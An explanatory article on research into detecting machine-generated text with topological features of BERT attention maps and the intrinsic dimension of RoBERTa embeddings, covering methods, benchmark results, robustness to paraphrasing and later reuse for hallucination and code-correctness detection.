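# Skoltech research on detecting machine-generated text with topology and intrinsic dimension

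## The detection problem, the researchers and the mathematics they used

Machine-generated text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. It is useful in education, in peer review and in fighting fake news and fake product reviews, and it gets harder as models write more fluently. Since 2021, researchers at the Skolkovo Institute of Science and Technology (Skoltech) in Moscow and several partner institutions have worked on an unusual approach. They run the passage through a language model and measure the shape of the numbers the model computes along the way, using topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with properties such as connectedness and holes.

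Most of this work is in two papers. Kushnareva, Cherniavskii and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Text Detection via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, studied tables of weights that link the words of a text to one another. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, studied intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which a set of points can vary. Detectors tend to fail on unfamiliar text. The 2021 team reported that their detector handled text from language models not included in its training better than most rivals did. The 2023 team made a broader claim, covering both new models and new subjects.

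### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar text

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of human-written and machine-written text. A score-based detector reduces a passage to one number, such as how well a language model can predict its words, and flags the passage if that number falls on the wrong side of a cut-off. A watermark is a statistical pattern that the operator of a generator (the language model that writes the text) plants in its output, so that anyone who knows the pattern can look for it. Watermarks require the operator's cooperation, and paraphrasing can destroy them. The 2021 Skoltech detector is a trained classifier that works on topological measurements, and the 2023 detector is score-based.

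Trained classifiers are close to perfect on text that resembles their training examples, but can fail on text from other sources. Tulchinskii and colleagues took RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook released in 2019, and fine-tuned it (continued its training on a narrower task) separately on Wikipedia-style passages, Reddit answers and answers from the question site StackExchange. GPT-3.5 wrote half the texts in each collection, and humans wrote the rest. The classifiers correctly labelled 99.0% to 99.9% of texts from the collection they had trained on, but only 38.8% to 69.0% of texts from the other two. The lowest score, 38.8%, came from the Reddit classifier on Wikipedia text and was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. Changing the generator reduced accuracy far less, and within the Wikipedia domain it never dropped below 93.3%.

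Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) found the same pattern in a much larger set of tests, reported in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*. They assembled 516,000 texts from seven language models, six prompt styles and four kinds of writing, and fine-tuned a separate detector for each combination. The detectors scored almost perfectly under the conditions they were trained on but poorly under others. The worst, trained on scientific abstracts, scored only 57% on news articles, while those trained on reviews or on questions and answers did better on news. The team then tested whether shifts in 80 linguistic features, such as verb tense and pronoun use, could explain the failures. Some features partly explained the failures when the generator changed. When the kind of writing changed, no single feature remained significant after a strict correction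 for multiple testing, so the failures probably come from many small differences combined. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) offers the compatible explanation that many detectors learn the stylistic habits of one dataset and few general signs of machine authorship.

Accuracy also combines two very different kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a detector wrongly calls machine-written, and in practice these are the errors that hurt people. A university that checks 10,000 honest essays at a false positive rate of 1% will wrongly flag about 100 students. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that the false positive rate is 1% and report the share of machine-written texts the detector still catches. Tulchinskii and colleagues use this measure to compare their detector with others. They call the result "accuracy", but it is a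 detection rate and is not comparable with the accuracies above.

The other common measure is ROC-AUC (also written AUROC), the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen machine-written text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, ROC-AUC is convenient for comparing methods but rather misleading about how a method would behave in use.

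In July 2026, Shen, Wang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* how misleading high detection scores can be. They first found that a plainly fine-tuned RoBERTa matches or beats several specialised detectors on the benchmarks that the detectors' designers had built. They then trained it on nine of the ten kinds of text in the MAGE benchmark and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for all ten. The average ROC-AUC was high, at 0.934, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector caught an average of 58.8% of machine-written texts, compared with 80.1% when it had seen every kind of text in training. It also gave 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts (60.4%) a raw machine probability of 0.95 or more.

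These figures are compatible because ROC-AUC depends only on how the scores rank the texts. If human-written texts score 0.96 and machine-written ones 0.99, the ranking is perfect, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 still labels every human-written text as machine-written. In one transfer between benchmarks, Shen and colleagues measured a ROC-AUC of 0.920 and a detection rate of 4.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. Pooling more training data did not close the gap. Adapting the detector with ten labelled examples of each class from the new kind of text, then combining the adapted and original versions, raised the average detection rate from 58.8% to 69.0%. This method works only when labelled examples of the new kind of text are available.

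In 2023, Tulchinskii and colleagues looked for a measurable property of human writing that stays the same when the subject, the generator or the writer's proficiency changes. A detector based on such a property would not need new examples for every new kind of text.

### Who did the work

The work called "Skoltech research" here was a collaboration with other institutions. The 2021 paper has nine authors, four of whom listed Skoltech as an affiliation: Daniil Cherniavskii, Serguei Barannikov, Alexander Bernstein and Evgeny Burnaev. Irina Piontkovskaya and the first author, Laida Kushnareva, were at Huawei Noah's Ark Lab, the Chinese company's AI research arm. Other authors came from HSE University in Moscow and from SberDevices, part of the Russian bank Sberbank's group.

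In October 2018 the Skolkovo innovation centre signed an agreement with Huawei that included a joint laboratory at Skoltech, according to Skolkovo (2018). Skoltech's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) mentions joint laboratories with both Huawei and Sberbank, and says Sberbank had become a founder of the institute. Neither document connects those laboratories to the detection papers, but these ties may help explain the industrial affiliations among the papers' authors.

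The affiliations listed on the second paper changed between versions, so a single list is weak evidence of where the researchers worked. The June 2023 version placed four of the eight authors at Huawei, including the first author, Eduard Tulchinskii, and did not list Skoltech, although Tulchinskii gave a Skoltech contact address. Cherniavskii and Burnaev were now listed under the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (AIRI) in Russia. The October 2023 version replaced Huawei with Skoltech and an "AI Foundation and Algorithm Lab", alongside AIRI, the French research organisation CNRS and the Steklov Institute of Mathematics in St Petersburg. Tulchinskii and colleagues presented the work that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

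In the first of two follow-up papers, *AI-generated text boundary detection with RoFT* (2023), Kushnareva, Gaintseva and colleagues tried to locate the point where a text changes from human-written to machine-written. In the second, *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues asked what intrinsic dimension measures. Four people who worked on the 2023 detector also worked on the 2025 paper, and none of them listed Skoltech as an affiliation on it.

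| Researcher | 2021 paper | 2023 paper, June version | Boundary paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kushnareva | Huawei | Huawei | AI Foundation and Algorithm Lab | Lomonosov Research Institute |
| Piontkovskaya | Huawei | Huawei | AI Foundation and Algorithm Lab | Lomonosov Research Institute |
| Tulchinskii | – | Huawei | Skoltech | Lomonosov Research Institute |
| Kuznetsov | – | Huawei | Skoltech | Lomonosov Research Institute |
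| Barannikov | Skoltech, CNRS | CNRS | Skoltech, CNRS | – |
| Cherniavskii | Skoltech | AIRI | – | – |
| Burnaev | Skoltech | AIRI | – | – |

Kushnareva and Piontkovskaya change affiliation together every time, which suggests a single team working under different institutional names, though this is inferred from the title pages. These two researchers give the work more continuity than any one institution does.

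### Tokens, embeddings and attention maps

Both detectors pass the text through a language model that can be unrelated to the generator. The 2021 detector uses BERT, which Google released in 2018, and the 2023 detector uses RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, for English text. The researchers use only the numbers each model computes internally as it processes the text.

The model first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. It then computes a token embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. "Bank" therefore gets a different embedding in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans. In the version of RoBERTa that Tulchinskii and colleagues used, each list has 768 numbers. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A text of 300 tokens becomes a cloud of 300 points,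 which the 2023 detector measures.

BERT and RoBERTa are transformers, networks that build up their embeddings layer by layer. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes how much every token contributes to the updated embedding of every other token. For a text of *m* tokens, with the current embeddings as the rows of a matrix *X*, Kushnareva and colleagues write the head's weights as

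W = softmax( (X W_Q)(X W_K)ᵀ / √d ).

W_Q and W_K are matrices that the model learned in training, and *d* is the length of an embedding. The product gives one raw number for each pair of tokens, dividing by √d keeps those numbers moderate, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The resulting *m*-by-*m* table is the attention map. The version of BERT in the 2021 paper has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 attention maps for every text. The researchers cut their texts to 128 tokens, but this still left more than two million weights per text, so they needed a way to summarise them.

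One option is to treat the tokens as dots and link two dots wherever the weight between them is above a threshold. But thresholds of 0.1 and 0.2 can give networks with different numbers of pieces and loops, and the data can't be used to tell which is right. Persistent homology avoids having to choose one by going through all the thresholds and recording what changes.

### Barcodes and spanning trees

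Four points lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7. A link joins any two points whose distance apart is at most a chosen threshold. At threshold 0 there are no links and four separate pieces. The threshold then rises slowly.

| Threshold | Link that joins two pieces | Pieces left | Bar that ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4 | none |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 3 | from 0 to 1, length 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 2 | from 0 to 2, length 2 |
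| 4 | 3 to 7 | 1 | from 0 to 4, length 4 |

Each piece exists from threshold 0 until it merges into another, and that interval is its bar. The list of bars is the barcode. One piece never merges into another, so its bar is infinite and the calculation usually omits it. The finite bars have lengths 1, 2 and 4, which sum to 7.

The minimum spanning tree of a set of points connects them all with the least total length of links. For the same points, it consists of the links 0–1, 1–3 and 3–7, and its length is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, which equals the total length of the finite bars. This match holds for any set of points. As the threshold rises, links become available in order of length. A link between two separate pieces merges them and ends one bar, while a link between two points already in the same piece changes nothing. Kruskal's algorithm builds a minimum spanning tree by keeping only the merging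 links, so each finite bar corresponds to one link of the tree, with the same length.

Persistent homology also records loops. For example, if four points lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, the four sides appear at threshold 1 and enclose a hole. At about 1.41 the diagonals appear, filled triangles cover the square, and the hole vanishes, so the loop's bar runs from 1 to about 1.41. Loop bars have no counterpart in the spanning tree and take longer to compute. Kushnareva and colleagues found that leaving out the loop measurements that were slowest to compute sped up their method considerably and lowered its performance only slightly.

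Attention maps contain weights where the example has distances, and a large weight means a close relation. The 2021 team therefore replaced each weight *w* by 1 − *w*, so that strongly related tokens lie close together. They also ignored direction, linking two tokens if the weight either way was large enough. The minimum spanning tree for these distances is the spanning tree with the greatest total attention weight. The paper gives the sum of the bars as 128 − *M* for a text of 128 tokens, where *M* is that total weight. A tree on 128 tokens has 127 links, so the finite bars add up to 127 − *M*, and the printed formula fits if the endless bar counts as 1. The choice of constant doesn't affect detection, because it shifts the sum equally for every text of that length.

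The sum of these bars was the key measurement in the 2021 detector. Using it alone, Kushnareva and colleagues reached 82% accuracy on one benchmark of human-written web text and output from the smallest GPT-2 model. The 2023 detector connects token embeddings with a minimum spanning tree and estimates intrinsic dimension from how fast the tree's length grows as points are added. For points on a line segment, the tree can never be longer than the segment, but it keeps lengthening as points are scattered over a square, and grows faster still in a cube.

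## The 2021 detector based on the topology of attention maps

Kushnareva and colleagues left BERT's weights unchanged and gave their measurements of its attention maps to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability. The classifier therefore receives only numbers that describe how BERT linked the words.

### From a passage to a list of measurements

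For each passage, cut to 128 tokens, the team treated BERT's 144 attention maps as graphs whose dots are tokens. At a threshold *t*, an arrow joins two tokens if the attention weight between them is at least *t*. A second version of the graph ignores direction. Raising this threshold removes links, because it applies to weights. (The barcodes run the other way, since they use the distance 1 − *w*.)

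The paper's example is the sentence "I love you" in head 6 of layer 1. BERT adds a marker at each end of the sentence, which makes five tokens.

| Threshold on the weights | Links | Pieces | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| higher | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| above every weight | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The number of loops follows from the other counts:

loops = links − tokens + pieces.

In the first row this gives 6 − 5 + 1 = 2.

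The first of three groups of features consists of counts like these, taken at several fixed thresholds. In the undirected graph, the team counted pieces and loops. In the directed graph, they counted arrows, closed routes that follow the arrows without visiting a token twice, and "strongly connected" groups, in which a path of arrows leads from any token to any other.

The second group summarises the barcodes, which cover all thresholds at once. It includes the sum, mean and variance of the bar lengths, the number of bars, how many begin or end before or after certain thresholds, and where the longest finite bar begins and ends. It also includes the entropy of the barcode, which is highest for a given number of bars when all the bars have the same length.

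The third group compares each graph with patterns that Kevin Clark and colleagues had found in BERT's attention in 2019. In these patterns every token attends to the previous token, to the next one, to the opening marker, to the separator marker or to punctuation. If *E* is the set of links in a head's graph and *E′* the set of links in the pattern, the distance between them is

d = √( |E △ E′| / (|E| + |E′|) ),

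where E △ E′ contains the links that occur in only one of the two. The distance is 0 for identical graphs and 1 for graphs with no link in common. With five tokens, for example, the previous-token pattern has four links. If a head's graph has three links and two of them belong to the pattern, then three links occur in only one graph, and the distance is √(3/7), or about 0.65.

Computing most of the features takes little time compared with running BERT. For a text of *n* tokens and embeddings of length *d*, the work in each attention head grows as n²d + nd². All the features except the directed cycles and the loop bars take time proportional to the number of links, which grows at most as n².

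### Results on three benchmarks

The team tested the detector on three collections, each half human-written and half machine-written. The first paired web pages from OpenAI's WebText collection with text from GPT-2 Small, the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The second paired Amazon product reviews with reviews by GPT-2 XL, which is 13 times larger and had been fine-tuned on such reviews. The third paired news articles with the output of GROVER, a model designed to write news. The team trained a separate classifier on each collection, using 40,000 texts from the first and 10,000 from each of the others.

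| Method (accuracy, %) | WebText, GPT-2 Small | Amazon reviews, GPT-2 XL | RealNews, GROVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word and word-pair frequencies | 68.1 | 54.2 | 56.9 |
| BERT, only the last layer trained | 77.4 | 54.4 | 53.8 |
| Acceptability score from BERT | 78.8 | 59.3 | 53.0 |
| BERT, fully fine-tuned | 88.7 | 60.1 | 62.9 |
| Graph counts | 86.9 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| Barcode statistics | 84.2 | 60.3 | 61.5 |
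| Distances to patterns | 85.4 | 61.0 | 62.3 |
| All three groups | 87.7 | 61.1 | 63.6 |

Kushnareva and colleagues describe their detector as on a par with fully fine-tuned BERT, and in the table the two are never more than one percentage point apart. With 5,000 test texts for WebText and 8,000 for each of the others, a gap of that size is roughly one to one and a half standard errors, so neither method is clearly ahead. The result is still notable for the topological features, because their detector trains only a logistic regression on frozen attention maps, whereas fine-tuning adjusts all of BERT's weights.

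But on reviews and news, where the detector was on a par with BERT, both were not far above the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. No method in the table exceeded 63.6%, so all of them mislabeled more than a third of the texts, which is too many for practical use.

WebText may have been so much easier because it had four times as much training data and its generator was the smallest GPT-2. Differences in vocabulary may also have helped. GPT-2 Small wrote by pure sampling, which draws each token from the model's full probability distribution, including very unlikely tokens. The machine-written half of WebText had a vocabulary of 532,000 words, against 220,000 for the human half. In the Amazon collection the two vocabularies were almost equal, and in the news collection the human one was larger. GROVER used top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens. Odd words probably made some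 of the GPT-2 Small texts easier to detect, which is consistent with the word-frequency baseline doing much better on WebText than on the other collections. The paper has no experiment that separates these causes.

These scores are outdated because GPT-2, released in 2019, is far weaker than the generators people use today. The method's 87.7% accuracy against the smallest version of GPT-2 can't be used to predict how well it would detect text from current models.

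### What the strongest feature measures

Kushnareva and colleagues' strongest feature is the sum of the connected-component bars, which reached 82% accuracy on WebText. They illustrate it with several heads, notably head 7 of layer 9, but do not specify whether the accuracy came from one head or from all of them. In their main example, the sum tends to be smaller for human-written text. A smaller sum means that BERT's attention is more concentrated on the links of the spanning tree than it is for GPT-2 text, where it spreads more evenly over all pairs of tokens. The team interpret the tree as a "skeleton" of the sentence and conclude that BERT's attention focuses more on sentence structure when a human wrote the text.

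The link between the measured difference in concentration and sentence structure is an interpretation. A spanning tree can be heavy because each token attends strongly to its neighbour, which gives a chain, or because every token attends to the same separator marker, which gives a star and has little to do with sentence structure. If the weights are the same, the sum of the bars is the same for both shapes. The paper also has no comparison with simpler measures of concentration, such as the average of each token's largest attention weight.

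Kushnareva and colleagues used probing experiments to test what linguistic information their features carry. In such an experiment, researchers train a small classifier to predict a known property of a sentence from some internal measurement, and if it succeeds, the measurement contains information about that property. The team used SentEval, a standard set of probing tasks, to compare the features from each head with the head's unprocessed output. Sentence length and the depth of the syntax tree remained detectable in the features, although in fewer heads or different layers. On most of the semantic tasks, the classifiers performed much worse with the features than with the unprocessed output. The detector therefore relies on surface form and syntax and captures little of the meaning, so it could not detect, for instance, that a fluent passage contradicts itself.

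### How far the robustness claim reaches

The claim that the detector works on unfamiliar generators is based on one experiment. The team trained it on text from GPT-2 Small and tested it on text from GPT-2 Medium, Large and XL (1.5 billion parameters). Fine-tuned BERT was slightly more accurate on GPT-2 Small, but the classifier that used only the graph counts lost the least accuracy as the generators got larger.

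Kushnareva and colleagues call this the most challenging setting, since the detector must transfer from the smallest model to larger ones. The shift is otherwise narrow, because all four generators have the same design, were trained on the same web text and generated text by pure sampling, and the human texts all came from the same source. The experiment is evidence that the detector is robust to the size of a GPT-2 model, but it did not test a different family of models, a different sampling method or a new subject.

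In *AEyeDE*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg (2026) tested attention maps more widely, but without topology. They averaged the maps over all layers and heads of a language model and trained an image-recognition network on the result. When they trained on one generator at a time and took the maps from a model of the same family, the ROC-AUC was between 0.988 and 0.999. When they pooled three generators for training and added a fourth, Mistral, to the test set, the ROC-AUC fell to between 0.79 and 0.81. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector then caught 57% to 59% of machine-written texts, still better than the rival methods in the same test. Paraphrased text reduced the ROC-AUC in the pooled setting to 0.62, lower than two of those rivals. Attention maps contain a strong signal about a known generator, but much of it disappears under conditions that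 the 2021 experiment did not include.

Synthetic speech is a closer parallel because the Skoltech group used bar lengths directly to detect it. In *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing*, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2022) computed the average bar length in each attention head of HuBERT, a speech model, and looked for heads that separated real voices from those of one synthesiser. The best head's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common, was 0.03% for one synthesiser and 36.5% for another. The best head also changed from one synthesiser to the next. On the full benchmark, which mixes many synthesisers, a classifier that used all the attention features had an equal error rate of 2.1%, compared with 1.5% for one that used HuBERT's averaged embeddings. The attention features were more successful at recognising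 emotions. On one benchmark with six emotions, combining them with topological measurements of the embeddings gave 80.2% accuracy, compared with 71.0% for the usual way of using HuBERT.

### Reuse for grammar

Eight of the 2021 paper's nine authors also worked on its first sequel, which was about grammar rather than machine-generated text. Cherniavskii, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2022), in *Acceptability Judgements via Examining the Topology of Attention Maps*, used the same three groups of features to predict whether linguists would accept a sentence. They scored the predictions by Matthews correlation, which is 0 for uninformative guesses and 1 for perfect ones. On CoLA, a collection of English example sentences from the linguistics literature, the features raised the score of a fine-tuned BERT from 0.580 to 0.725. The gain was much smaller, from 0.536 to 0.565, on CoLA sentences from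 sources not used in training. On Swedish sentences, the full feature set slightly lowered the score of a fine-tuned Swedish BERT. A related topological score matched human performance at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair.

*Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need* (2022) extended the approach to sentiment and spam. *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformers' Predictions via Topological Analysis of the Attention Matrices* (2023) used it to estimate a classifier's confidence in its predictions, and *Vulnerability Detection via Topological Analysis of Attention Maps* (2024) used it to detect insecure code.

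The 2021 paper did not compare its topological features with simpler attention measures. AlMarri made that comparison in November 2026, in *Zero-Dimensional Attention Topology for Linguistic Acceptability*, but for judging grammar rather than detecting machine-generated text. One classifier used ten numbers to summarise the connected-component bars of each BERT head, including the sum, mean and entropy. The other used four elementary statistics per head, such as the average of each token's largest attention weight.

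| Matthews correlation on CoLA | Same sources as training | Other sources |
|---|---|---|
| Connected-component bars | 0.585 | 0.438 |
| Simple attention statistics | 0.639 | 0.508 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.599 | 0.545 |

The topological features came last in both columns, even though there were two and a half times as many of them as simple statistics. This evidence against them is not decisive, because on sentences from other sources the 95% interval for their deficit against the simple statistics runs from 0.140 to just past zero. AlMarri also tested only one BERT model on one dataset, and left out the loops, the directed counts and the pattern distances.

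AlMarri also proved that these summaries reveal the length of the text. A text of *n* tokens has *n* − 1 finite bars, so dividing the sum of the bars by their mean and adding 1 gives *n*. A detector could therefore pick up differences in length that have nothing to do with authorship. The 2021 benchmarks limit this risk, since the team cut all texts at 128 tokens and the WebText and news samples were on average at least four times longer. AlMarri's second result is that the bars lose information about direction. Adding a circular flow of attention from token A to B to C and back to A can leave every bar unchanged. Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura (2026), in *Self-Attention as Transport*, proved a similar limit for a family of hallucination detectors that use the spectrum of the attention matrix. In the 2021 detector, the directed graph counts could recover some of the lost information.

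### Reuse for hallucinations

Since 2025, most new work on attention topology has concerned hallucinations, which are fluent model output that is false or that the source material does not support. The method suits this problem better than authorship detection in one respect, because the person checking for hallucinations often has access to the model that wrote the answer and can inspect the attention maps produced as it wrote.

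In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025), Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues studied answers that a model bases on documents in its prompt. Barannikov, who worked on the 2021 detector, co-wrote the paper. Their method, TOHA, sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero and measures the total length of the shortest set of links that attaches every answer token to the prompt. A large total means the answer is only loosely connected to the documents. TOHA averages this score over at most ten attention heads, which it selects with a small labelled sample. With the model Mistral-7B, the ROC-AUC was 0.96 on one question-answering benchmark and 0.76 on another, but only 0.60 on news summaries, where a simple measure of the model's uncertainty did equally well.

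In *HalluZig* (2026), Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey of Purdue University tracked how loops form and break from one layer to the next. For Llama-2-7B on Wikipedia-style passages, their best version reached a ROC-AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for an earlier attention-based score. At a false positive rate of 5%, it detected only 27% of the hallucinated passages.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) offers a simpler explanation of why such methods work. An attention sink is a token that attracts a large share of attention although it carries little meaning, often the marker at the start of the text. Links to a sink have large weights and so count as short distances, which means a minimum spanning tree is likely to include them. Binkowski and colleagues argue that TOHA's score therefore depends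 partly on sinks. Their own detector uses only the largest sink scores in each head, and it beat the other attention-based methods, including TOHA's score, in most of their tests on seven datasets and four models. If the same holds for BERT, the heavier spanning trees of human-written text could partly reflect attention to markers, which would weaken the "skeleton" interpretation. None of these studies tested this on human and machine text.

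Three researchers from the Skoltech papers, Tulchinskii, Burnaev and Barannikov, have since applied the approach to program code. *CodeTD* (Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether generated code is correct without running it, based on how strongly the code is connected to the task description. For the model DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the ROC-AUC was 0.864 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, against 0.817 for the best rival. On BigCodeBench, which the team consider the most relevant to practice, it was 0.692 against 0.676. Training on one benchmark and testing on another lowered the scores, though CodeTD still transferred better than its rivals in 80% of cases. The rivals included three other attention-based detectors from an earlier paper by Binkowski's group, but not the group's newer sink detector.

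## The 2023 detector based on intrinsic dimension

The 2021 detector uses BERT's attention maps, which show how strongly the model links the tokens of a passage. In 2023 Tulchinskii and colleagues instead used the token embeddings to compute a single number for each passage, its intrinsic dimension. Burnaev and Khamadeev, in *Persistent homology helped robust detection of AI-generated texts*, call this detector "robust and universal". Burnaev worked on the detector, and the article is on the website of AIRI, one of the institutes involved.

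Recent models write fluently and make few mistakes within a sentence, so the team looked for a property of the whole passage. They treated each text as a cloud of points, with one point for each token, and left out the two markers that RoBERTa adds at the ends. They found that the clouds of machine-written texts tend to have a lower dimension than those of human-written texts. The finding is empirical, and they left its cause to further study.

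### From a cloud of points to a dimension

The method uses the fact that a minimum spanning tree grows faster in spaces of higher dimension. Suppose *n* points lie scattered evenly over a region with *d* dimensions. Each point has about 1/*n* of the volume to itself, so the typical distance to a neighbour is proportional to *n*^(−1/d). The tree has *n* − 1 links of roughly that length, so its total length *L* grows in proportion to *n*^(1 − 1/d). On a square, for example, it grows as the square root of *n*, and in a cube as *n*^(2/3). On logarithmic axes this relation is a straight line:

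log L = (1 − 1/d) · log n + constant

If the slope of the line is *k*, the dimension is 1/(1 − *k*). Tulchinskii and colleagues call the result the persistent homology dimension, or PHD, because the links of the tree match the bars of the barcode. They compute it for each text as follows:

1. Choose eight subset sizes, evenly spaced from 40 tokens up to the whole text.
2. For each size, draw seven random subsets of the tokens, measure the spanning tree of each and keep the median length.
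3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the eight sizes and the eight medians.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 twice with new random draws, average the three slopes and convert the average to a dimension.

The repetition is meant to stabilize the estimate. A simpler version of the procedure, published by Birdal and colleagues in 2021, gave results that varied by up to 35% between random draws on point clouds this small and uneven. It could also give a negative dimension, which happens when the fitted slope is greater than 1.

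The dimension estimate is very sensitive to noise. A text with dimension 9 has a slope of 1 − 1/9 = 0.889, and one with dimension 7.5 has a slope of 0.867. From 40 points to 300, the first text's tree grows about 6.0 times longer and the second's about 5.7 times. The detector has to pick up this difference of less than 5% from a single passage. Near dimension 9, an error of 0.01 in the slope changes the estimate by about 0.8, roughly half the gap between human and machine text.

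The growth law is also a theorem about independent random points whose number increases without limit, but the tokens of a text depend on one another, and 300 points are very few for nine dimensions (a regular grid of 300 points would have fewer than two along each axis). PHD is therefore better understood as a score for how the tree grows than as a count of directions. It can still be useful for detection if it separates the two kinds of text.

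The value of the intrinsic dimension also depends on how it is estimated. For the same human-written Wikipedia articles, PHD averaged 9.5, while the estimators TwoNN and MADA gave 5.9 and 366, the latter with a spread of 1,410. Maximum-likelihood estimation (MLE), which uses only the distances between near neighbours, averaged 11.8. Tulchinskii and colleagues chose PHD after trials on artificial point sets of known dimension, where it was the only one of four leading estimators that tolerated noise. MLE came second, and the team kept it for comparison. PHD also changes with the language model that supplies the embeddings, and is lower for smaller models. It changes, too, if the link lengths are raised to a power before being added up. The team used plain lengths throughout and wrote that this choice needed more investigation.

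### The gap between human and machine text

Human-written English had an average PHD of 9.5 in Wikipedia articles, 9.2 in Reddit stories and 9.6 in StackExchange answers. Machine-written text averaged about 8 in the team's main comparison. The team also measured human text at about 9 in several languages with alphabets and about 7 in Chinese, with machine text about 1.5 lower in each.

The similarity of the three English averages is the main evidence that human writing has a stable dimension, although later research found that dimension varies with genre. In the paper's appendix, one of the other estimators, MOM, gave 11.1 for Wikipedia and 12.1 for StackExchange but only 5.5 for the Reddit stories, so the agreement between genres depends partly on the choice of estimator.

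Individual texts vary widely around these averages, with a spread of 1.0 to 1.3 for human-written English, nearly as large as the gap between the averages. If human and machine-generated texts both followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.3 and means 1.5 apart, a random human text would have a higher dimension than a random machine-generated one about 79% of the time. This is close to the ROC-AUC of 0.781 the team measured for English. The difference between the averages is clear across thousands of texts, but the dimension of a single text is weak evidence about who wrote it.

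### Detection rates and paraphrasing

The detector is a logistic regression with PHD as its only input, so it amounts to a cut-off on the PHD value. The team first compared it with four other methods that work on text from any source. Two were detectors offered to the public, GPTZero and OpenAI's classifier. The other two were DetectGPT, which measures how the probability of a passage changes when its wording changes slightly, and RankGen, a model designed to rank possible continuations of a text.

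The comparison followed an experiment in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023), and the scores of the four other detectors come from that paper. Krishna and colleagues built DIPPER, a model that rewrites whole paragraphs while keeping their meaning, and found that its paraphrases easily got past existing detectors. The table gives the percentage of machine-written texts that each method caught at a false positive rate of 1%. The generators continued Wikipedia passages. One of them, OPT, is an openly available model with 13 billion parameters.

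| Generator | PHD | MLE | OpenAI | DetectGPT | RankGen | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 25.2 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 70.3 | 13.5 | 13.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, paraphrased | 27.6 | 19.7 | 14.8 | 4.6 | 28.5 | 1.2 |
| OPT | 28.0 | 26.7 | 11.3 | 14.3 | 3.2 | 8.7 |
| OPT, paraphrased | 30.2 | 22.1 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5, paraphrased | 41.2 | 33.3 | 15.6 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 1.8 |

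PHD outperformed all four other detectors in four of the six rows. DetectGPT did much better than PHD on unaltered GPT-2 text, but it had the advantage of using GPT-2 to score the passages. RankGen did slightly better on paraphrased GPT-2 text. The four other detectors were weak, however. OpenAI's classifier was the best of them on GPT-3.5 text, and OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023 because of its low accuracy, according to *AI for scientific integrity*, an article on tools for checking manuscripts. PHD detected ten percentage points more of the GPT-3.5 texts than the classifier did, but still missed 60% of them.

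The MLE dimension, which needs no spanning tree or persistent homology, did better than PHD, the topological estimator, on unaltered GPT-3.5 text, with 46.7% against 40.0%. Low dimension therefore seems to be a real property of these texts that more than one estimator can detect.

PHD's main advantage over MLE is its resistance to paraphrasing. Tulchinskii and colleagues call it "invulnerable" to DIPPER, since its detection rate on GPT-3.5 text went from 40.0% to 41.2% while MLE's fell to 33.3%. The rise of 1.2 percentage points means little because it amounts to about three texts in a GPT-3.5 test set that the appendix lists as 260 pairs. With 260 human texts and a false positive rate of 1%, the two or three human texts with the lowest dimensions determine the cut-off.

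The heaviest paraphrasing raised the average PHD of the GPT-3.5 texts from 7.30 to 7.51, which should make them harder to detect. Changes of wording caused nearly all of this rise, and reordering had almost no effect. The team suggests that the rise came mostly from texts whose dimension was already high enough to avoid detection, which would leave the detection rate unchanged. This is plausible, but they tested only one paraphraser, which was not designed to raise the dimension.

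### New subjects and new generators

The team then compared PHD with the fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers that did so badly on unfamiliar subjects. Those classifiers averaged 51% on collections they had not trained on. PHD averaged 80% on the same texts, and its accuracy stayed between 77% and 86% whichever collections the team used. (The headings of two PHD columns, Wikipedia and Reddit, appear to be swapped in the paper, because the Wikipedia result in the test of generators matches the column headed Reddit. The range is the same either way.)

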